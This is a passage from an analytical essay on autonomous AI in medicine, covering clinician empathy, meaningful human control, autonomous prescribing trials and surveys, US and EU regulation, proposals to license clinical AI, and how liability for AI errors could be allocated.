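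Perry's argument is more persuasive when a doctor's effort is evidence of her reliability. A doctor who stays after her shift to explain a scan will probably also track down a lost test result, so her effort gives the patient a reason to trust her. A machine's kind words give no such assurance. But a hospital can check the machine's record to see whether it tracks down lost results, and that record may be better evidence than a doctor's manner.

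A carer's effort can also burden the person receiving care. *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) cites research in which some elderly patients in Japan preferred care from a robot because they did not feel they had to give anything back. Someone who needs help using the toilet six times a day may be glad that the helper isn't making a sacrifice. Graves and Compson still consider care given only by robots dystopian, but they hope machines can add compassion in places such as dementia wards, where human carers are overstretched.

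Perry's remaining claim is that it matters in itself for another person to choose to care about you. This is part of the claim that doctors owe patients empathy whether or not it improves results, which no rating study can settle. If every patient gave a machine full marks, even after learning what it was, a critic could still say that patients had learned to accept less than they deserved. The lowest mark from every patient would be a strong practical reason not to use the machine, but it wouldn't prove that doctors have a duty to feel anything.

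### Whether AI will give doctors more time

Perry and Inzlicht both start from the fact that human empathy is scarce. The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes AI will make it less scarce. He thinks AI's greatest benefit will be restoring "the human touch" by relieving doctors of the administrative work and mental strain that keep them from getting to know their patients.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley disagrees, arguing in *Data over dialogue* (2023) that medical AI is more likely to harm trust, empathy and communication between doctors and patients than to improve them.

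He and Sparrow objected that hospitals may simply see more patients. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in five hours, spending ten minutes talking to each and five on paperwork. If AI takes over the paperwork, the hospital could let her talk to each patient for 15 minutes or have her see 30 patients for ten minutes each. The second choice brings in more money if the hospital charges by the visit, and it may also be fairer if ten people are waiting for an appointment. The same hours can't go to both longer conversations and shorter queues, although supporters of AI often promise both.

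AI may also shorten patients' conversations with doctors. Richter and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. Some patients were probably glad of the shorter consultation, but others may have wanted to talk about what the result meant for them.

Hatherley's prediction depends on what managers do with the time AI saves, so better software alone wouldn't be enough to disprove it. Researchers could test it by comparing the length of appointments before and after hospitals adopt AI, and by asking patients whether they had enough time to talk. If he is right, letting machines make decisions so that people can care for patients will work only where hospitals set aside paid time for that care.

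## What meaningful human control requires

If a hospital lets a machine choose treatments so that its staff can spend more time with patients, somebody still has to answer for the machine's mistakes. Opponents of delegation say this accountability is one of the things a medical decision needs besides a good result. Having a doctor sign every order means little if the doctor has no time to think or no real power to refuse. Meaningful human control keeps human agency and responsibility real rather than nominal. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether it requires a clinician to approve each decision.

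### Harm that nobody answers for

Suppose an AI service renews a woman's blood thinner without a doctor's approval. Her kidneys have begun to fail, so the drug builds up in her body, and she dies of a bleed. The developers had tested the software as carefully as anyone could expect, and the clinic bought it because it had done well in a trial. Her doctor never saw the request. If none of these people had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame, no one can fairly be held responsible for her death. This is called a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, for learning machines that their makers can't fully predict.

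The worry about responsibility gaps concerns automated decisions that a person would have had to answer for if they had made them. When a patient dies of a rare reaction to a correctly prescribed drug, no one is to blame, but there is no responsibility gap. A doctor who renewed the blood thinner without asking about the woman's kidneys, however, would owe her family an explanation, and that duty shouldn't disappear because a clinic automated the task.

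Blame is only part of the problem. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, point out that doctors who lose control of a system may be unable to justify a treatment to the patient or meet their own professional standards, even when the treatment works.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* considers the objection that medicine already spreads responsibility across large teams. It answers that team members can explain their own contributions and colleagues can question them, whereas nobody may be able to reconstruct why an opaque AI made its recommendation. This is a good argument against opaque systems, but some autonomous systems are not opaque. For example, no doctor approved the ranking produced by Britain's liver score, but anyone with the formula and a patient's test results could recalculate it.

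### An idea from the debate on weapons

The demand for meaningful human control came from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections to these weapons. They may fail to tell civilians from combatants, it may be wrong in principle to let a machine control life and death, and nobody may be responsible if one commits a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should stay in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them. The principle was popular, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required.

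The term specifies "meaningful" control because a person can take part in a decision without controlling it. A soldier who presses a button "in a reflex when a light goes on" may have no information about the target and no other option. Another soldier may have time and information but misunderstand what the weapon can do.

Experts on weapons also disagreed about case-by-case approval. Peter Asaro and others wanted an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it began. Roorda thought commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, which require them to plan an operation and choose suitable weapons beforehand. In medicine, a doctor could similarly approve each prescription or approve a protocol in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a machine from a distance and ahead of time. But they doubt that existing military procedures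 are enough, because a commander may follow them without understanding the weapon.

### Tracking and tracing

Their own account adapts a theory of personal responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition, because even a very strong reason can't move them. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. But a person who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to rely on the coin. A hospital that relies on a machine is in much the same position, provided it knows what it has chosen.

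For machines, the first condition becomes tracking, which means that a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The American algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar flaw, with worse consequences.

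High accuracy on familiar cases is therefore not enough to establish tracking. The audits that look for bias by changing one detail of a case can also test for tracking, if some of the changes should alter the output. A cancer program that recommends the harsh treatment to both Ana and Ruth, whatever they say about their priorities, does not track their reasons.

Designers can also achieve tracking by making the machine's task easier. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists could stay under control in a lane without them. Similarly, a renewal service that can't judge the risks of a drug in pregnancy could send every pregnant patient to a doctor.

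Tracing requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. In the case of the blood thinner, the developers might have known that the software ignored kidney function but assumed that doctors would check it. The doctors might have accepted responsibility but assumed that the software checked it. Nobody would then have met both parts of the condition, even though everyone had been conscientious.

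Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. Similarly, a doctor who switched on a renewal service without asking what it checks could be responsible for a death a year later, even if she never saw the patient's request. If the developers had made the service's limits hard to discover, more of the responsibility would lie with them.

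A machine that acts without case-by-case approval can meet both conditions for meaningful human control. An insulin pump responds to the wearer's glucose, and the doctor who prescribes it can know its limits and accept responsibility for choosing it. A doctor who signs forty of a system's orders an hour may neither know its limits nor accept responsibility for its use. If so, her signature doesn't bring the system under meaningful control, although someone else's work might.

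Control does not make a decision good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, and is guilty for that reason. An insurer that deliberately built software to refuse valid claims would also be in control. The two conditions also leave open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a machine must respond to them. Public rules usually matter more than one driver's preferences in traffic, while Ruth's own preferences matter most in choosing her cancer treatment.

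### Enabling, exercising and evaluating control

Early work on meaningful human control in medicine gave the term several meanings. According to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, Braun and colleagues (2021) wanted a human to be legally accountable for the AI's decisions, people to have a say in how others use their data, and clinicians to have the authority to decide when to follow the AI. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find this account too general to determine whether a particular clinician controls a particular system.

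*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications on health, from 2016 to 2021, that used the term "meaningful human control". Of these, 28 had no more than two paragraphs on it, and only eight mentioned tracking and tracing. The publications named clinicians as the people in control 25 times and patients only five times.

The three reviewers propose dividing the work into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. For a renewal service, developers could enable control by recording the reasons for each decision, and lawmakers by setting limits. Doctors and patients could exercise it by changing or stopping a renewal. Someone else would then evaluate whether these arrangements worked. The reviewed publications covered evaluation least.

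Evaluation matters more once doctors stop approving each case, as in the later stages of Utah's pilots. Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a month, and a fault affects one patient in 1,000. If doctors review each decision with probability *r*, the chance that they review at least one of *n* faulty decisions is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If an AI makes 10 faulty decisions a month and reviewers check a random 5% of all its decisions, they have only a 40% chance of seeing at least one faulty decision in the first month. That chance reaches 95% after six months, but by then the fault has affected 60 patients. Doubling the sample to 10% raises the first month's chance to 65%. The reviewers also have to recognise the fault when they see it. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against common errors but is slow to catch rare ones. For drugs that can kill, evaluators would do better to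 look for particular dangers, for example by checking the record of every patient on a blood thinner who later went to hospital with a bleed.

Hille and colleagues also warn that "meaningful human control" could become a label that replaces moral judgement. A hospital might show that it controls a system without showing that it ought to use the system. Some of the publications they reviewed also saw a risk in keeping human control. One suggested that surgeons may have to give up control in some emergencies because a robot acting alone would do the patient more good.

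### When nobody believes the patient

A machine can't respond to a reason it never receives. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use this point to connect control with epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge. Their main case is NarxCare, American software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors and pharmacists see the score in the patient's record and decide whether to supply opioids.

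The maker has not fully disclosed how the score works. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues that it uses misleading signs of addiction, such as a criminal record, a past sexual assault or a long journey to a pharmacy. Rural patients often have to travel far, and people with complicated illnesses often see several doctors. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged because they seemed to be shopping around for drugs had cancer.

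A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, because of a high score. It later turned out that her record included drugs prescribed for her pet. She could have quickly explained this, but nobody gave her the chance.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which a patient's knowledge can go missing:

- Staff treat the patient as a source of data, like a blood sample, and not as someone who can explain things.
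- After repeated dismissals, the patient loses the confidence or ability to speak up.
- The patient could still speak but decides to say as little as possible, expecting disbelief.

The evidence is strongest for the first. It includes the woman's case and a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to a new patient with a worrying prescription history unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify. The other two are plausible, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly infer them from how people react to dismissal in other settings. Some patients also mislead doctors to get opioids, so believing every patient would not solve the problem. A fair system would let patients see their score, challenge it and get a correction from someone with the power to make one.

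Doctors have less control over NarxCare than its advisory role suggests. Oliva argues that a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score risks legal liability and even the loss of her licence. She may therefore be afraid to use her judgement, even though there is a human in the loop for every prescription. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* makes the general point that advice can have the influence of a decision when clinicians routinely defer to it, when it determines access to treatment, or when their institution makes it hard to depart from it.

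This case suggests that a doctor's approval doesn't guarantee control, but it doesn't show that removing the doctor would help. A machine that refused opioids based on the same score would make the same mistake about the pet's medicine, and the patient would have one fewer person to appeal to.

### A clinician who owns the decision

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* sets a stricter standard for control. It starts from the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an "internal morality", duties that follow from its purpose of helping a sick person. In their account, a clinician publicly commits to using her knowledge for the patient's good. She then has to work out what may be wrong, what medicine can do about it, and what she should do for this patient.

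AI can help with the first two tasks, but the paper reserves the last for a human. It argues that AI can't bear a clinician's responsibility for applying general knowledge to an individual, responding to that person's suffering, and recognising when the usual course of action would be wrong. A doctor might, for example, suspend a standard protocol to protect a dying patient's dignity.

The paper sets out five requirements for protecting this role. Clinicians must be able to overrule the AI, and no workflow may push them into accepting its advice. They must understand its outputs well enough to judge them. Patients must know when clinicians use AI in their care, and clinicians must be free to choose among the available tools. A workflow can push clinicians toward agreement even if it allows them to disagree, for example by letting a radiologist accept an AI's finding with one click but requiring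 a written justification to reject it.

The last demand is less convincing. The paper says that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not limit the clinician's choice of diagnostic and decision-support tools. Ruth could then refuse a treatment but not the program that helped choose it. This protects professional autonomy, but it conflicts with the right to refuse AI that Ploug and Holm defend. It is also odd in a theory that puts the patient's good first.

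Parsons and Rodman reach a similar position without relying on a theory of medicine's purpose. In their October 2026 commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, which UVA Research News quotes, they define the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows." Clinicians can fill this role only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out, so a doctor who signs orders without reading them would fail this test too.

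"Fully autonomous medical decisions by AI: justice, patient autonomy and empathy" gives two reasons why it matters that a decision-maker has a stake in the outcome. First, real patients often differ from those in clinical trials, so good doctors sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to answer for doing so. Second, people who know they will have to answer for a result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". For example, a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

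Having something to lose can also distort a doctor's judgement. Doctors who use NarxCare have a great deal to lose, which is why some may refuse pain relief to patients who need it. A doctor who fears a complaint may likewise order a scan that benefits only her. Doctors make better decisions when they stand to lose by harming the patient, but can make worse ones when they could be penalised for departing from a score.

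The two accounts of control give different verdicts on some familiar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tracking and tracing | A clinician decides and owns the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor discusses the AI's advice with the patient, then chooses | Can pass | Passes |
| A doctor signs forty orders an hour without reading them | Her signature doesn't help it pass | Fails |
| An AI service renews pills under a protocol, and doctors check a sample | Can pass | Fails |
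| A cardiologist programs a patient's implanted defibrillator, which then acts alone | Can pass | Passes only if programming it counts as deciding |

The defibrillator is a problem for anyone who insists that a clinician must own the decision. If the cardiologist can own a shock that the device delivers years later, it's unclear why a doctor can't own a renewal that she authorised in advance. Perhaps the difference is that the cardiologist chose the settings for one patient whom she had examined, while a protocol covers strangers. If so, a doctor who knows a patient could let the AI renew his pills for a year, within limits that she chose for him and would answer for. That wouldn't help people who have no doctor, whose need is the best argument for delegation.

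For those people, insisting on ownership could mean that nobody decides on their treatment. Tracking and tracing seem a better minimum standard for routine decisions with an agreed goal, provided that named people accept responsibility for the service. Parsons and Rodman's standard is better suited to choices like Ruth's, because reasonable patients differ and the right answer may emerge only in conversation. Even in those choices, the patient has the most at stake, and the clinician's ownership of the decision should not displace the patient's.

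### A prescription subject to veto

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, although the voice assistant for insulin did something similar. The trial, at a hospital in Tianjin, China, involved patients who received blood-forming cells from a partly matched donor. Such patients can develop graft-versus-host disease, a dangerous complication in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. An algorithm called daGOAT analysed laboratory data and prescribed the immunosuppressant ruxolitinib, subject to a physician's veto.

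The dose depended on the risk the algorithm predicted. According to BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, a copy of the trial's registration, patients at moderate risk would take 2.5 milligrams twice a day until at least day 60 after the transplant, and stop after day 100. Patients at low risk would get the usual preventive treatment. If a patient's white blood cells fell dangerously low, the plan allowed for halving or stopping the drug. Syfrah, which tracks clinical trials, lists a target of 115 participants.

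This design does well on tracing. The team that developed the algorithm also tested it, so the people who understood its limits were close to the patients. If another hospital bought the algorithm, its doctors would have to learn those limits, and somebody there would have to accept responsibility for using it.

Tracking is harder to judge. The algorithm responded to medical facts relevant to avoiding a severe attack, a goal nearly every patient shares. But an immunosuppressant can raise a patient's risk of infection, and patients may differ over how much of that risk to accept. Laboratory data can't show this preference, so a doctor would have to ask the patient, or the system would need a way to take the answer into account.

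The veto meets Parsons and Rodman's standard only if the physician thinks about each prescription. Utah's draft law would count the arrangement as delegation if prescriptions took effect whenever the physician did nothing. A physician who vetoes nothing may have an excellent algorithm or may have stopped checking, so the number of vetoes alone can't show whether she has real control. Researchers could test this by planting a few wrong prescriptions, as in the experiments on automation bias, but in old or invented cases.

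*Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, a 2025 paper by the same team, reports that the trial suggested both physicians and patients can be receptive to autonomous prescribing. The team did not assume this would hold elsewhere and planned to survey other doctors. Acceptance in one specialist hospital, where physicians kept a veto, is weak evidence that doctors or patients would accept a service without a physician veto.

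### What American prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs about AI that prescribes them without a clinician reviewing each decision. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical needs and 14% for those with them. It was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for new prescriptions of any kind.

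These clinicians were familiar with AI, since 86% used it at work. But most came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the answers probably lean negative. Prescribers also have a professional interest in keeping their authority. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether autonomous prescribing is safe, though they are good evidence of how much resistance a hospital would meet if it introduced the practice.

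The clinicians agreed more about what a safe system would need. Two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI to prescribe unless it stopped and passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. This requires the AI's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 decisions, about 900 should be correct. Clinicians rated the safety of calibrated and uncalibrated systems on a five-point scale, compared with a system that never escalates. The calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. They seem to have thought that unreliable escalation is less safe than none, perhaps because people are less careful when they expect the AI to pass on difficult cases.

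Clinicians also wanted different help depending on why the AI was uncertain. When the evidence supports several treatments and even a perfect system could not identify one as clearly best, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the AI has too little data on similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% preferred no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues favour giving no recommendation in the second case, because automation bias could lead a doctor to follow what is little more than a guess.

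When the clinicians imagined that a patient had suffered a serious drug reaction, they held organisations such as the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible than individuals. They held the patient least responsible, although the patient had consented to the AI. When the AI had passed them the case and they had agreed with its choice, they accepted more responsibility themselves if the AI had been unsure than if it had been confident. This is close to what Parsons and Rodman want, because clinicians accept responsibility more readily for decisions they had a real chance to think about. But in written comments, some refused to take any responsibility for an AI's mistakes, so a hospital can't make clinicians accept responsibility just by assigning it to them.

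LaRocco and colleagues conclude that the conditions for safe prescribing remove much of what people usually mean by autonomy. In their view, a system that stops when it is uncertain, reports the kind of uncertainty and exposes its reasoning for audit would resemble a closely supervised adviser. That is true only of the cases it passes to a clinician. A service that referred the same share of requests as Utah's renewal AI did at first would still decide 72% of requests alone, even if it recorded its reasons.

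How much autonomy remains therefore depends largely on the confidence level below which the machine has to stop. A high threshold sends more patients to a doctor and makes them wait, while a low one lets more errors through. A company that sells the service as a way to save doctors' time has a reason to set the threshold low. Only 5.3% of the clinicians wanted AI companies to set it, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or another body representing several groups.

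## Who licenses the machine and who is liable

Regulators decide how much medicine a machine may practise when they set the confidence level below which it must stop. Health law gives them little guidance. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) points out that the law assumes licensed professionals and healthcare institutions make the decisions and answer for the errors. That assumption still holds for most medical AI. For example, a physician issues the final report when using the radiology software described in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026). The eye-screening system IDx-DR is a rare exception.

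### American rules on who may decide

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including software, while the states license the people who practise medicine. An AI that prescribes by itself resembles both a device and a practitioner.

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the FDA's January 2026 guidance on this exemption distinguishes exempt software from devices more clearly, and autonomous agents count as devices. When they wrote, the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. However, guidance only explains how the FDA interprets the law, and the agency can choose not to enforce its rules, as it has signalled in Utah.

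H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe, where it could prescribe them, or whether a physician would have to review its choices. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) quotes the physician Stephan Fihn, who called the idea premature. Representative David Schweikert, whose similar 2023 bill never left committee, introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

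California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI software to help review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still approve treatment automatically. This difference makes sense, because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, whereas the main risk of approving too much is that the insurer loses money.

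Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that US states are considering more than 250 bills that affect AI. Some would tighten human control. *Governing AI in Mental Health* notes, for example, that bills in Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada would require clinicians to verify AI's output in mental healthcare.

### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical AI is in this group because device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the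 system.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a hospital could argue that a renewal service complies if trained staff watch it and can stop it. On that reading, the article requires something close to meaningful human control, and a human in the loop is only one way to provide it.

The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The start was delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards on how to comply. They had published only one by October 2026.

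Article 14 in its present form may never apply to medical AI. A new clause, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. It has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments only buy time.

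Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, also applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. When the decision uses health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who consents keeps the right to human intervention and can contest the decision. The article therefore allows autonomous care for patients who choose it, which respects their autonomy better than a ban would.

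A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A medical score that doctors nearly always follow could raise the same question.

### A licence modelled on a doctor's

Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about whether AI decides better without a doctor, but they agree that autonomous AI should need a licence. They published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in JAMA in late April 2026 with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that the FDA's framework for drugs and devices is "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems" (quoted in Axios, *AI doctors without guardrails*, 2026).

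In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how the proposal would apply to an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its doctors:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does in residency. Clinicians review its cases until it has treated a set number of patients well enough.
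3. It receives a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It passes serious cases, and those outside its scope, to a human.
4. The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, funded by developers' fees, to certify that clinical AI is competent. States could not set a different standard of competence, but would still regulate supervision and scope of practice. Clinics would have to test the AI on their own patients and report harm. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital.

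The licence is temporary, so an AI that failed its renewal would lose it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), an earlier proposal whose approach Bergman and his co-authors endorse, describes how a regulator could act sooner. Digital licensing boards would receive complaints, and could put an AI on probation, require a correction, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list the models they had disciplined. A hospital could also switch off a model that missed its targets, without waiting for the board.

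The exams would exclude few current systems. GPT-4 already scored about 90% on questions in the style of the licensing exam, and Obuchowicz and colleagues warn that such scores mainly measure recall and pattern recognition, and that the models may have seen similar questions in training. The supervised period is therefore the more important test, but it can miss rare errors. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

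3/*n*

An AI that has handled 1,000 cases without a serious error could still have a serious error rate as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A clinic with 30 visits a day, 250 days a year, would take four years to reach that number.

A new doctor's residency can't rule out rare errors either, but one doctor treats far fewer patients than a widely used AI, so those errors put fewer people at risk. Licensing the AI separately for each setting reduces the risk, but it also slows the spread of a good system to other clinics without doctors. A regulator could combine results from many clinics, as long as they all used the same version.

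### A licence for the company

A model bill for American states would license the company that runs the AI. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wrote the bill. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. A draft also appears as the *Clinical AI Services Act* of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model laws among state legislators. A draft becomes ALEC's official policy only if its members and board approve it.

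| | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | ALEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | A new federal office | A state licensing division |
| Who holds it | The AI, for one setting | The company, at first within limits and later statewide |
| Standard | At least the median human exam score, then supervised practice | At least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider |
| Prescribing | Only with a clinician, in Bergman's example | Any drug within the approved scope, except controlled substances |
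| How the licence ends | It expires unless renewed | The state can suspend or revoke it, for example if safety declines |

The draft has some strong protections for patients. The company would owe them a duty of loyalty and could not show advertisements during a consultation. Patients would have to acknowledge that no human routinely oversees the service. The company would have to keep a record of each software version for two years so that auditors could reconstruct a decision.

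Other clauses favour the company. If the state missed its deadline, usually 90 days, the company could get a provisional licence for up to another 90 days by swearing that it met the requirements. During the trial period, the law would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. The record-keeping requirement would not cover parts of the system that the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, although a mistake may have come from those parts.

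The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) presents the bill as "anti-protectionism", meaning regulators must not use rules to protect human professionals' incomes. That aim is reasonable, but under the ALEC draft, a new rule that materially restricts AI providers would need approval from two-thirds of the advisory board, substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and proof that no milder rule would work. These requirements protect companies already in the market and could delay a safety rule until patients have been hurt.

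### Five answers to one missed interaction

Suppose Daniel takes simvastatin for his cholesterol. A hospital's autonomous AI service prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin for his chest infection. Together the two drugs can break down muscle and damage the kidneys. The AI had a list of his drugs, but a recent update made it miss this interaction. No doctor saw the prescription, and the pharmacy had no record of the simvastatin. Daniel spends three weeks in hospital, and his medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

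| Who is liable | Who pays Daniel | Who has a reason to prevent the next error |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician | Her malpractice insurer, if she was careless | The clinician, who may be unable to change the software |
| The hospital, without proof of fault | The hospital or its insurer | The hospital, which can monitor, replace or switch off the AI |
| The maker | The maker or its insurer, if the AI was defective | The maker, which can correct every copy |
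| An insurance fund | Everyone who pays into it | Contributors, but only if those who cause more harm pay more |
| The AI as a legal person | The AI, from money that people set aside for it | Its owners, but only up to the amount they could lose |

Iong would keep the treating physician liable when AI only gives advice, because she decides whether to follow it. A court might then blame her for following bad advice or, as AI improves, for ignoring good advice. In Daniel's case, the closest equivalent to a treating physician is the doctor who approved the service's protocol, and she had no way of knowing about the update. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, puts arrangements that shift liability to clinicians who lack meaningful control in its "red zone" of uses to avoid without formal evidence and governance.

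For fully autonomous systems, Iong favours strict liability for the organisation that uses the AI, combined with compulsory insurance. Daniel would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which is a large advantage for a sick man who can't inspect the software. Strict liability also puts the cost on the organisation that gains from using the AI. The main objection is that a poor rural clinic might avoid a useful system because it fears a lawsuit. Iong answers that insurance can spread the cost, and that a clinic can sign a contract requiring the maker to reimburse it.

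The maker is best placed to correct the software, but Daniel would usually have to prove that the software was defective. That is hard when an AI keeps learning after its sale, because the maker can argue that the product was sound when sold. The EU proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Iong would hold makers liable for defects and require them to keep monitoring their systems after sale. According to Penn LDI's summary, Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, but move liability to developers as the AI becomes more autonomous.

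Dividing the bill between hospital and maker sounds fair, but it can weaken both parties' reasons to act. Let *s* be the share of each loss that a party pays, *f* the number of injuries a year that a safety measure would prevent, *L* the loss from each injury and *B* the yearly cost of the measure. A party saves money by paying for the measure by itself when

*s* × *f* × *L* > *B*

Suppose better testing of updates would cost $60,000 a year and prevent one injury like Daniel's every two years. Those injuries would cost an average of $100,000 a year, so a party that paid for all of them would save money by testing. If the hospital and the maker each paid half of the injury costs, testing would save each only $50,000 a year, so neither would pay for it alone. They could agree to share the cost of testing, but it is simpler for Daniel to claim everything from the hospital, and for the hospital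 to require the maker by contract to repay losses that the software caused.

An insurance fund could pay Daniel quickly, even if the maker had gone bankrupt. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) suggested that governments consider no-fault funds for people injured by medical AI. But if every hospital paid the same contribution, a careless hospital would not save money by improving. Charging hospitals with worse records more would restore the incentive to be careful, although small hospitals have too few injuries for their records to be a reliable measure of safety.

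Treating the AI as a legal person would help Daniel only if someone had given it money or insurance. A fine can't deter software, and the AI's makers and owners could use its legal status to avoid paying compensation themselves. Iong rejects the idea for this reason and reports that no jurisdiction has fully adopted it. A company is also a legal person, but people run it and can lose their jobs if it harms someone.

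Strict liability for the hospital, with a right to recover from the maker, therefore seems the best of the five for Daniel. It still needs enough insurance, because one bad update can injure many patients at once. The ALEC draft's example is cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, though the amount is meant to reflect the number of patients. If the update injured 20 people as badly as Daniel, their losses would be $4 million.

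### What the professional bodies and the WHO want

The AMA's August 2026 framework describes physicians' "enduring responsibilities" as human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* presents its policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, but the AMA does not rule out every kind of authority for machines. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, an October framework holds that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and poses four questions to guide liability and licensing.

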